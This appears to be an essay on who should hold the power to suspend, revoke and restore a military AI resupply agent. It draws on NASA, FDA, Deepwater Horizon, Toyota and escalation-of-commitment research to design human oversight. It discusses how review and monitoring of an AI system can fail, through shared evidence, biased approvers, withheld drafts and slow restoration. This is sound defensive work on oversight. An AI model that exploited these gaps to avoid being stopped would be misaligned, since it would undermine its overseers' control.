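Restoring use after a stop is the least developed part of almost every regime. A provider that has repaired its ambulance system has a commercial reason to consider the repair good enough, and so does an AI company that has paused its own release. Under the bank guidance, validators with no stake in the model examine it, which offers some protection.

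The regimes also differ in whether partial restrictions are routine. Bank risk staff can limit a model to small loans without accusing anyone of misconduct, and the model's owner can expect to regain the wider scope with better evidence. None of the company frameworks gives a comparable role to a named person outside the team that wants to release the model. A headquarters could create such a role by giving an officer outside the logistics staff the authority to limit the resupply agent to fuel and water, and access to the record of every draft officers have corrected.

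## Whether the approver should also hold the power to revoke

In the model approval for the resupply agent, Major General Claire Osborne accepted the risk and signed. US federal security rules let the official who authorises a system rescind the authorisation, and under similar rules Osborne would hold both powers. The 2011 bank guidance instead allowed risk control staff to restrict a model whose use they had no stake in. The argument for separating the two powers has three premises:

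- **Approvers are invested in their decision.** Osborne assured the commander that the agent was ready, and the headquarters then moved six planners to other work. Revoking the approval would suggest that she had been wrong.
- **Investment biases the reading of bad news.** When the agent pairs a weapon with the wrong ammunition, Osborne is more likely than a stranger to call it an isolated mistake.
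- **Someone without that investment would act sooner.** A newcomer has no past decision to defend.

Even if all three are true, acting sooner is better only when the agent is unsound. A newcomer who suspended every agent in the first week would act soonest, but would also suspend any sound ones.

### Bank executives and their loans

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for persisting with a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, trace it to people's wish to behave consistently and to justify themselves in their own eyes and other people's.

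Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, looked for the effect in 132 California banks over nine years. A bank can acknowledge that a loan has gone wrong by setting money aside for the expected loss, which is called a provision, or by writing the loan off. The researchers expected the executives responsible for the loans to put off these steps and their successors to take them. Provisions and write-offs did follow changes of senior management. The researchers also tested whether banks were replacing executives because of the losses, and found that provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover.

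That check does not rule out a common cause. Palvia (2010), in *Management Turnover, Regulatory Oversight, and Performance*, found that executives left US community banks more often when the bank performed weakly or regulators rated it poorly. A critical bank examiner could therefore cause both an executive's departure and the write-offs that follow.

Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, point out that incoming chief executives know less about a bank's risks and may change its policies to protect themselves. An executive who writes off doubtful loans in the first month can blame the predecessor, and any loan that later recovers will make the new executive's results look better. Some of those loans may have been sound. The California study is therefore good evidence that successors act sooner, but much weaker evidence that they judge better.

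### Experiments on failing projects

Experiments can exclude some of these explanations, because the researchers decide who inherits a project. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior executives to decide whether to stop a failing new product. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing, and the researchers tested five ways to reduce it. Better information did little, and so did asking executives to set their own stopping rule at launch. The two most effective methods were committing executives in advance to a predetermined rule and having a new person make the later decision. Using a new person worked slightly better than the rule, but neither removed the bias completely.

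Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, adapted the materials for 128 MBA students. Some approved a new engine valve and reconsidered it two years later, while others inherited it at that point. The valve's market share had slipped to 23.75%, and half the students had a stopping rule that required at least 25%. In a second experiment, the share was 9.5% and the minimum was 10%.

Dunegan and colleagues tested 123 employees of an engineering firm. Participants imagined that either they or a predecessor had authorised $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. The firm had spent $60,000 of this, and the customer would probably buy elsewhere. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing meant an average loss of $80,000, compared with a certain loss of $60,000 from stopping. Half the participants read that the original decision had shown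 good judgement, and half that it had shown poor judgement.

| Experiment | Condition | Original decision-makers who continued | New decision-makers who continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, share of 23.75% | No stopping rule | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Liang, share of 23.75% | Minimum of 25% | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| Liang, share of 9.5% | No stopping rule | 60% | 25% |
| Liang, share of 9.5% | Minimum of 10% | 65% | 56% |
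| Dunegan and colleagues | Praise for the original decision | 68% | 39% |
| Dunegan and colleagues | Criticism of the original decision | 31% | 50% |

Without a stopping rule, Liang's newcomers were roughly half as likely to continue as the people who had launched the valve. When the result fell just short of a stated minimum, most newcomers continued too, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance. Liang suggests that the minimum became a new, easier goal that seemed within reach. A newcomer might be as tempted as Osborne to give the resupply agent another week if its ammunition reserve fell only slightly past the limit. Software that removes the agent's permission at the limit would take that choice away from both.

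In the engineering firm, replacing the decision-maker made little difference overall. Half of the original decision-makers continued, compared with 45% of the newcomers. How others had described the original decision mattered more, since people who read that they had judged badly were the least likely to continue. Dunegan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original decision-maker and being blunt about disappointing results. But they gave every participant accurate information, whereas officers who expect blame may keep bad drafts to themselves, and Osborne cannot act on drafts she doesn't know about.

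The way an approver makes the first decision can also reduce the bias. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented some initial decisions as real options, meaning investments that leave open a later choice to continue or stop. People who had made the first decision this way took later bad news more seriously, and keeping them on produced better results than replacing them. An approval that expires in three months is similar, because Osborne knows when she signs that she will have to decide again. Nobody appears to have tested whether an expiring approval has the same effect on officials who approve AI systems.

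These experiments support the claim that approvers tend to defend their decisions, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the circumstances. The experiments also concern money, and no participant faced an inquiry into a death. Carroll's study of security authorisations suggests that fear of blame for a breach could instead make officials revoke too quickly.

### Waivers at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

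One programme controlled the shuttle's schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to depart from a requirement. The shuttle had 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the craft and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers (over 1,160) had gone unreviewed for ten years. The programme also provided most of the money for its safety staff.

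While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the crew was in danger without evidence the pictures might have provided. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, programme leaders had decided long before any analysis began that the foam strike was only a maintenance problem.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers from the standards. Warwick, reporting for Flightglobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA headquarters would directly fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

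The board's main comparison was with the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which separates technical authority from programme management and had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy programme also had constant training, a director who served for at least eight years and a habit of seeking out dissent, so its record cannot show how much the separation contributed.

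The NASA evidence counts more strongly against giving the power to revoke to a programme manager than against giving it to Osborne. The shuttle's managers were judging risks while trying to keep to a launch schedule. An approving official outside the programme would have a past decision to defend, but no delivery date to meet. Moving the power from the programme manager to Osborne would therefore achieve part of what the board wanted, even if she also signed the approval.

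### What NASA adopted

SpaceNews reports that Sean O'Keefe, then head of NASA, called the technical authority one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations and chose a retired admiral, Walter Cantrell, to guide the work. NASA placed the new authority in its chief engineer's office, where designated experts with funding from outside the programmes ruled on requirements and waivers. According to SpaceRef, the task group that assessed NASA's return to flight judged that this arrangement met the intent of the board's management recommendations. A new administrator soon changed it, and by 2006 NASA was moving the authority into its ordinary engineering departments.

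NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the later rules, under which engineering, safety and medical authorities have their own lines of command and funding outside the programmes. If a programme asks for relief from one of their requirements, their ruling is binding. The programme can accept the ruling, withdraw its request or appeal. An appeal can rise level by level to the administrator, who is responsible for both the mission and its safety.

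A programme can still relax standards that it set for itself. In one of NASA's examples, a project that adds an extra safety margin to a pressure tank may later drop it, but needs the technical authority's approval to go below the agency's minimum. A headquarters could treat the resupply agent's memory the same way. If the approval allows notes on 600 plans and the staff choose a limit of 300, they could return to 600 themselves but would need outside consent to go higher.

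The technical authorities can also object to a programme's other decisions, but the manager may generally proceed "at risk" during the dispute after informing the next level up. That default may suit a long engineering project, where managers can often correct a design before anyone flies. It would work badly for the resupply agent, which would draft another 40 plans each day the dispute lasted.

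The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, and none ended in disaster. That record does not establish that the reform worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would still have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 flights without a loss.

### The drug-safety debate

The US debate over the painkiller Vioxx was more directly about whether approvers should judge their own approvals. The FDA approved Merck's Vioxx in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking an older painkiller, but the drug's label did not include this finding until April 2002. In September 2004 independent monitors recommended stopping a later trial because patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug within days.

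In 2004, the FDA office that approved new drugs also decided how to respond to dangers discovered after they went on sale. A separate drug safety office studied reports of harm but could only advise. David Graham, who worked in the safety office, told a Senate committee that November that this arrangement was a conflict of interest. Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed an independent centre within the FDA with authority over drugs already on sale.

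The main objection was that nobody can judge a drug's harm without considering its benefit. Vioxx was less likely than older painkillers to cause serious stomach bleeding, so a patient with a history of bleeding and a healthy heart might reasonably have accepted its risks. A centre that handled mainly reports of harm could overlook such patients. In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval.

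In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require label changes, new studies and restrictions on how companies distribute a drug. It also told the agency to build a monitoring system covering the health records of 100 million people. Congress did not create the independent centre. The safety office later gained a larger role in decisions about drugs on sale, but the FDA kept approval and withdrawal within the same drug centre.

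These reforms addressed other possible causes of the slow response to Vioxx. Before 2007 the FDA had to negotiate label changes with manufacturers, so the delay may have been due as much to the agency's weak powers as to its approvers' reluctance. An independent centre with the same powers would also have had to negotiate. The case gives some reason to strengthen safety staff, but it does not show that approvers should lose the power to act.

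### The case for keeping the powers together

Approvers have the advantage of knowing the evidence. If the resupply agent starts sending fuel by a longer road, Osborne may remember that testers worried about a weak bridge on the shorter one, while a newcomer could mistake the detour for a fault. Good records reduce this advantage. The Navy's reactor programme documents the reasons for every technical requirement, so a successor can find out why a rule exists. But records seldom contain everything an approver learned from months of talking to testers, so even an independent reviewer should question Osborne before deciding.

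Dividing the power can also make it unclear who is responsible. If Osborne and a safety office can both revoke the approval, each may wait for the other to act, and after an accident each can say that the other had the same reports. The Columbia investigators themselves warned that extra protective layers add complexity and are not always the best choice.

NASA had each party certify something different. Engineers certified that the requirements were enough for safe flight, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and safety staff certified that the manager had complied. For the resupply agent, the safety office could be responsible for judging whether the agent is still within its approved limits, and Osborne for judging whether those limits are still acceptable.

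An office that is held responsible only for harm is likely to suspend too many agents, as in the earlier cost example. Its staff would look prudent each time, because nobody can easily prove that a suspended agent would have done no harm. The office should therefore have to report the losses its suspensions cause, such as late deliveries and planners' time.

Separating approval from revocation could make approvals more careless. If Osborne knows the safety office will withdraw a bad agent, she has less reason to refuse a doubtful one. She should still have to answer for approvals that the office later revokes.

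### The arithmetic of two reviewers

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which one person's approval is enough for a project with those in which several people must approve it. Requiring more approvals lets fewer bad projects through but rejects more good ones. Likewise, requiring more people to agree before an AI system is stopped prevents some mistaken stops but makes it more likely that a system that should be stopped stays in use.

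Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of unsound systems and wrongly object to 20% of sound ones, and that their errors are independent. If either reviewer can stop a system alone, an unsound system stays in use only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But the reviewers also stop 36% of sound systems, because the chance that neither objects to a sound one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If both must agree to stop a system, they stop only 4% of sound systems but leave 36% of unsound ones in use.

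| Rule | Unsound systems missed | Sound systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 20% |
| Either reviewer may stop | 4% | 36% |
| Both must agree to stop | 36% | 4% |

The last two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree. In this example, they disagree about 32% of unsound systems and 32% of sound ones, so their disagreement is no evidence either way. The better rule therefore depends on how likely the system was to be unsound before they reviewed it. If continuing with an unsound system does nine times as much harm as stopping a sound one, requiring agreement is better when that probability is below 10%, and letting either reviewer stop the system is better when it is above 10%. At 2%, the average harm is 0.10 units if agreement is required and 0.36 if either reviewer may stop the system. If an alarm has raised the probability to 29%, the averages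 are 0.97 and 0.36. An institution could therefore require agreement in routine reviews and let either reviewer stop the system after an alarm.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two reviewers making separate errors. If both rely on the same test report and read it the same way, they miss the same 20% of unsound systems.

A less extreme case is more likely in practice. Suppose 15% of unsound systems have a fault that the shared report does not reveal. Both reviewers miss all of these, and each independently misses another 5% of unsound systems. Even if either reviewer can stop a system, about 15% of unsound ones still get approved, nearly four times the 4% that would if the reviewers' errors were independent. Seeing officers' corrections to the agent's drafts would help a second reviewer more than reading the same report.

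Reviewers may also work less carefully when they know somebody else is checking. If each catches only 60% of unsound systems, the two together catch 84%, hardly more than one careful reviewer would. If each still objects to 20% of sound systems, together they still stop 36% of those.

### Four designs

There are at least four ways to assign the power to stop the resupply agent.

| Design | Main advantage | Main danger | Where it fits best |
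|---|---|---|---|
| Approver alone | One informed person weighs both kinds of error | Osborne defends her decision or cannot be reached | Low-risk tools with approvals that expire |
| Independent body alone | It has no past decision to defend | It learns of problems late or counts only the harm | Serious faults that appear only in pooled records |
| Either may stop | Few unsound agents escape if the two use separate evidence | They stop many sound agents, or each waits for the other | Agents that have already set off an alarm |
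| Local suspension, with central revocation and restoration | Staff on the spot act quickly, and the centre sees every copy | The centre is slow to return a sound agent | Many copies used by different commands |

Suppose three headquarters use copies of the agent under the last design. At two in the morning, a logistics officer finds a plan with the wrong ammunition, and the commander suspends that headquarters' copy. The commander can suspend only that copy, just as Air Force commanders have this power only over their own aircraft. An administrator removes the agent's permissions and notifies a central safety office, which has the records from all three headquarters. By the next night, the office must restore the copy, narrow its use, extend the suspension, or revoke the approval everywhere.

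The short deadline makes mistaken suspensions much less harmful. If stopping a sound agent for 180 days does 1 unit of harm, stopping it for one day does about 0.006 units. Suspending 36% of sound agents would do an average of 0.002 units of harm per sound agent instead of 0.36. This assumes that staff can take over for a day without trouble, which may be false during an offensive.

The rule for restoration should be stricter. If the office has revoked the approval, Osborne and the office should both have to agree before the agent returns. With the same error rates and separate evidence, they would wrongly clear only 4% of unsound agents, but they would hold back 36% of sound ones after the first review. They therefore need new test results to consider and a date for a second review. In the meantime, they could let the agent plan fuel and water.

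The central office must also be able to act without waiting for a commander, because a commander who depends on the agent may be as reluctant as Osborne to stop it. Osborne should keep her own power to revoke, since she may be the first to see the danger. The research on commitment supports adding someone who can revoke when she is reluctant to, but it doesn't support taking the power away from her.

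### Staff and data for an independent office

NASA had tried to create an independent safety office long before Columbia. After the Challenger accident in 1986, investigators called for one with direct authority across the agency and enough staff to oversee the agency's work. NASA set up an office at headquarters but did not give it that authority. In 1990 congressional auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. A task force reported in 2002 that NASA still had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission.

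The safety staff also lacked good data. One of NASA's main problem databases included only foam strikes that somebody had formally declared anomalies, which hid the full trend. An independent reviewer who used it would have been relying on the programme's judgement about which strikes mattered. A safety office for the resupply agent would have the same problem if it received only the drafts that the logistics staff chose to report, so it should have access to every draft and correction.

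The Pentagon already has an office outside its weapon programmes that oversees realistic testing, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. But the Senate committee's defence bill would give the office more duties, including ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected in realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt.

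The office cannot revoke an approval, but the officials who can need evidence from outside the programme, which takes time to produce. Grading 600 of the resupply agent's plans takes 100 hours. In a third of that time, testers could grade only 200, and even if they found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. At 40 plans a day, a 1.5% rate would mean three serious errors every five days.

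## Why people entitled to stop a system often do not

A commander's power to suspend the resupply agent protects nobody if the officer on duty sees a bad plan and does nothing. Many dangerous industries give workers a formal power to halt their work, usually called stop-work authority. The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had this power and did not use it on the day the rig exploded. By contrast, workers at one Toyota plant called for a stop about 2,000 times a week.

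### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the rig, killing 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton shared responsibility with BP for the cementing. All three companies had stop-work policies, and Transocean's gave every employee a duty, not just a right, to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident.

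Every witness who testified to the federal investigation knew about the authority to stop work, according to the report published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator. Nobody used it that day, although the crew encountered numerous anomalies. The investigators listed the failure to use it as a contributing cause of the blowout, but they also found no evidence that the crew were aware of the anomalies. Both findings can be true if the crew saw odd readings but did not recognise what they meant.

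One such reading came from a negative pressure test. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) explains that this test simulates the conditions in a well after the rig has left. The crew removed some of the heavy drilling fluid that held back the oil and gas, to check whether the well would stay sealed without it. The seal had failed, but the crew misread the results and carried on because they believed the well had passed.

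BP had also not told its contractors about all the risks it knew of. A month earlier, auditors from Lloyd's Register had warned that Transocean's front-line crews probably believed they understood every hazard when they did not. The crew's authority to stop was therefore of little use, because they lacked information that other people had.

Fear may have mattered too. Energy Voice reports that about 54% of Deepwater Horizon workers in the Lloyd's Register survey said they feared reprisals for reporting problems. Yet Eblin Group's *Fear Kills* reports that more than 97% felt encouraged to suggest safety improvements, and that almost all thought managers would act on a concern within the rig's immediate control. Workers may have felt free to report a loose handrail but not to challenge a decision made on shore. The survey does not show that fear kept anyone silent on 20 April, and investigators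 found that the crew were unaware of the anomalies, which suggests another explanation.

The rig employees had a financial incentive to continue. Cost-related measures determined 60% of their bonuses, and safety determined 20%. The investigators found no evidence that Transocean directly rewarded anyone for putting off maintenance, but they concluded that the bonus scheme gave employees conflicting priorities.

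Even managers were unsure of their authority. Three days before the blowout, John Guide, who managed the well's operations for BP from shore, complained to his own manager about constant last-minute changes. Guide asked what his authority was and wrote, "I do not know what I can and can't do."

### The rule that followed

After the Macondo blowout, US regulators required offshore operators to give everyone on board the "responsibility and authority" to stop work when danger is imminent. In the fourth volume of its Macondo investigation, CSB (2016) objected that BP and Transocean already had such programmes when the well blew out, and it identified three weaknesses.

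The first reason is that managers may criticise a worker with a duty to stop for a stop that proves unnecessary, while investigators may blame the same worker for an accident that a stop would have prevented. Some workers may then avoid looking closely at dangerous jobs, because nobody can blame them for ignoring a danger they did not see. British rules impose no such duty on offshore workers' elected safety representatives. Their Norwegian counterparts may halt dangerous work and are not liable for the resulting losses.

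Another problem is requiring danger to be "imminent" before anyone may order a stop. The CSB argued that losing a critical safeguard should justify a stop even if no accident is about to happen. Similarly, an officer should be able to stop the resupply agent when the check for old stock figures fails, without waiting for an old figure to appear in a plan.

The third weakness is that, under the US rule, a person chosen by management decides when the danger has passed. A worker who expects that person to restart the job in ten minutes has little reason to risk an argument. In Britain, Norway and Australia, a regulator can settle such a dispute. The CSB expected workers and managers to resolve most disputes themselves, and thought the right to call in a regulator would encourage them to.

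The UK Ministry of Defence's out-of-use rule for AI has the first of these weaknesses, because everyone shares the duty to act. If each approval named one person with that duty, everyone else would only have to report what they see.

### The Toyota cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or, in some plants, presses a button. A lamp shows where the problem is, and a supervisor hurries over to help. The line keeps moving to a fixed position, the end of one complete work cycle, and stops there only if the two of them have not solved the problem. LeanBlog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes this procedure from the company's booklet and gives the interval between the pull and the stop as perhaps 5 to 30 seconds.

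The delay lets workers pull the cord often with little lost production. LeanBlog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, compared with about twice a week at Ford. If the Toyota plant ran for 80 hours a week, that was one pull every 2.4 minutes, and stopping the whole plant for one minute each time would have lost 33 of those hours. With the fixed position, most pulls take only a little of a team leader's time.

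Toyota keeps some of its team leaders' time free from making parts so that they can respond when a worker calls for help. When nobody calls, they investigate the causes of earlier calls, as LeanBlog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains. The company also expects workers to pull the cord if they are in doubt. Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* warns that other organisations cannot get the same benefits by copying the cord alone. These accounts come from admirers of Toyota's methods, so they are better evidence of how the system is meant to work than of how it works on every shift.

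| | Offshore stop-work authority | Toyota cord |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker needs to know | That the work is dangerous | That something looks wrong |
| First effect | The job stops | A team leader comes, and the line keeps moving for a few seconds |
| Cost of a mistaken call | Lost rig time, which affected bonuses on Deepwater Horizon | Usually a little of the team leader's time |
| Who responds | Under the later US rule, a person chosen by management decides when to restart | A team leader who has been left free to help |
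| Treatment of the caller | Many on Deepwater Horizon feared reprisals for reporting problems | The company expects calls, even doubtful ones |

A headquarters could build something similar. An officer who doubts one of the resupply agent's drafts presses a button, and a second officer reads the draft while the agent keeps working. If a convoy leaves 12 hours after an officer releases its plan, its departure is the fixed position. The two officers have until then to settle the doubt. If they cannot, the convoy waits or leaves on a plan drafted by hand.

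The cord also has limits as a model, because a car worker can often see a badly fitted part, but nobody could detect a gradual fall in the ammunition reserve from a single draft.

### Studies of stop-work authority

Researchers have seldom studied how workers decide to stop work. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping depends on the circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. Workers could be deterred by fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the danger, or worry about their jobs. A written policy helped because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping.

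Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, watched people at work instead of relying on what they remembered. One of the researchers accompanied six repair crews, ten operators in all, during a three-month study of a water company. Crews stopped often, usually by handing the job to another crew. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs.

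The crews did not regard stopping a job as brave, or even as a decision about safety. They stopped because a bigger crew might do the job more easily, or because the repair might run past the end of the shift. Dispatchers did not ask them to justify stopping. But when a job was urgent and no other crew was available, they carried on.

Written procedures had much less effect. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when an operator realised that a job lay inside a rail corridor and needed a rail observer. All but one crew said that some checklist items were impossible to follow, and they saw no point in stopping over them because the next crew would face the same problem.

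The study counted any job that a crew considered leaving unfinished, whatever the reason, so its figures do not measure how often people stop dangerous work. Ten operators at one company are also a small sample. Still, for the resupply agent, the finding implies that an officer is more likely to reject a doubtful plan if a planner is available to write another. If the headquarters has moved its planners to other work, the officer is in the same position as a repair crew with an urgent leak and nobody to call.

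Other evidence is weaker still. *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017) is a master's thesis based on six interviews in western Canada. *Study Results for Stop Work Authority* (RAD Group, 2011), a consultancy's press release, reports that companies wrongly assume employees know how to stop unsafe work. None of these studies tests whether stop-work authority reduces accidents, and none concerns AI. Readers can use them to find ideas to try in a headquarters, but not to estimate how much those ideas would help.

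### The moral crumple zone

After an accident with an automated system, investigators can usually find somebody who might have prevented it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that person, the nearest human operator, may be blamed despite having had little control over what the system did. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. EPIC's summary of the idea notes that this can happen by accident or by design.

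Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car, according to an Observer column on Memex. Elish developed the concept from a few prominent accidents and the press coverage of them, so it explains how blame can fall on the wrong people but not how often it does. Operators can also deserve some of the blame.

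The officer who reads the resupply agent's drafts could easily end up in this position. Suppose the headquarters raises the number of drafts from 40 a day to 120 without adding a reader. In an eight-hour shift, the time for each draft falls from 12 minutes to four. If a battalion then receives the wrong ammunition, the record will show that the officer approved the plan, but not that the officer had only about four minutes to check it.

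Naming a risk owner can move the same problem up the hierarchy. Suppose Major General Osborne, who signed the agent's approval, gets one summary a month, and the agent drafts 1,200 plans in that time. She is responsible for dozens of other systems, and the administrator who could remove the agent's permissions does not report to her. She lacks the information to notice a fault, the time to investigate it, and the power to act on it. In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli writes that a commander whose system acts before anyone can intervene "owns the consequence but never owned the decision."

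There is a good case that a named owner is still better than none. An officer who sees a bad plan at least knows whom to call. Osborne can demand better reports and refuse to sign until she gets them. If nobody senior is named, the blame is more likely to fall on the officer who released the plan.

The reply holds only if Osborne can refuse the role or change its terms. Otherwise naming her may do harm, because everyone else will assume that somebody is watching the agent. The headquarters can check whether she is able to suspend the agent by asking her to do it in an exercise before the agent enters service. If she needs someone else's permission, the approval should either give her the power to suspend it herself or name the person who has that power as a second owner.

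### Stopping too readily

If a headquarters punishes officers only for harm, they may stop the agent too readily, as an independent safety office might. Suppose any of ten officers can suspend the resupply agent for a day, and each does so needlessly on one day in a hundred. If they act independently, the agent will be out of use on almost 10% of days, or about 17 days in six months, even though no officer is especially timid and each can defend every decision. If the staff can draft only 16 of the 40 daily plans by hand, about 400 plans will go undrafted on those days.

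The loss is greater in war because an opponent benefits from it. Oktenli argues that slowing autonomous systems to human speed would give an advantage to an adversary who does not do the same. He would let a system take low-stakes, reversible actions on its own, but make it pause for a limited time before a high-stakes one. The system would abort if no authorisation arrived in that time.

That default suits a missile better than a supply convoy. If a missile stays on its launcher, the target may still be there later, though even that delay can cost lives. Soldiers in hot weather may die if their water doesn't arrive. For the resupply agent, the safe default is often a simpler plan, such as repeating the last delivery an officer checked.

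### Conditions for a usable power

A headquarters that wants its staff to stop the agent when they should, and only then, needs to arrange five things.

Officers should be able to see directly how old each stock figure is, which of the agent's notes influenced the draft, and what their colleagues have recently corrected. If they see only the finished plan, they can't catch faults that aren't visible in it. The Deepwater Horizon crew depended on other companies to tell them about risks, and some of that information never reached them.

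Holding one draft for a second reader takes ten minutes of that reader's time. Even if only one hold in 50 catches a serious error, that is about eight hours of reading per error caught, which is worthwhile if the error would have left a battalion without ammunition. Suspending the whole agent should remain possible, but an officer with a vague doubt should not have to choose between doing that and doing nothing.

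If an officer stops a system in good faith and the plan turns out to be sound, the stop should not count against the officer in a performance review. Acting in good faith means reporting honestly what prompted the stop and withholding nothing relevant. The protection must extend to contractors, who made up 118 of the 126 people aboard Deepwater Horizon. After a fatal explosion on another Gulf platform in 2012, investigators found that contractors had not stopped the work because they feared losing their jobs. A headquarters whose administrators work for a contractor should therefore write the protection into the contract.

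If only stops needed a written reason, as refusals do under the Pentagon's counter-drone memo, a tired officer might let a doubtful plan through to avoid the paperwork. Both the officer who holds a plan and the second reader who releases it should therefore record why, and one sentence should be enough. A supervisor could also use these records to see whether some officers hold far more sound plans than others, and help them without punishing anyone. After an accident, the records would show what each person knew at the time, making it harder to put all the blame on whoever was nearest.

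Havinga and colleagues cite research in which assertiveness training made people more willing to challenge their superiors during exercises. But they report that the wider aviation training programmes that included it have not been shown to improve safety. Exercises should therefore test the response to a challenge as well as the officer's willingness to make one. Someone outside the logistics staff could slip a faulty plan among the drafts at night, with a software block to keep it from reaching a depot. The exercise would measure whether the officer noticed, how soon the second reader answered, and whether the administrator could remove the agent's permissions before a convoy would have left.

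One successful exercise proves little. Even after 12 monthly exercises without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 22%. A year of weekly exercises without a failure would bring it below 6%, if the staff and the agent did not change much over that time.
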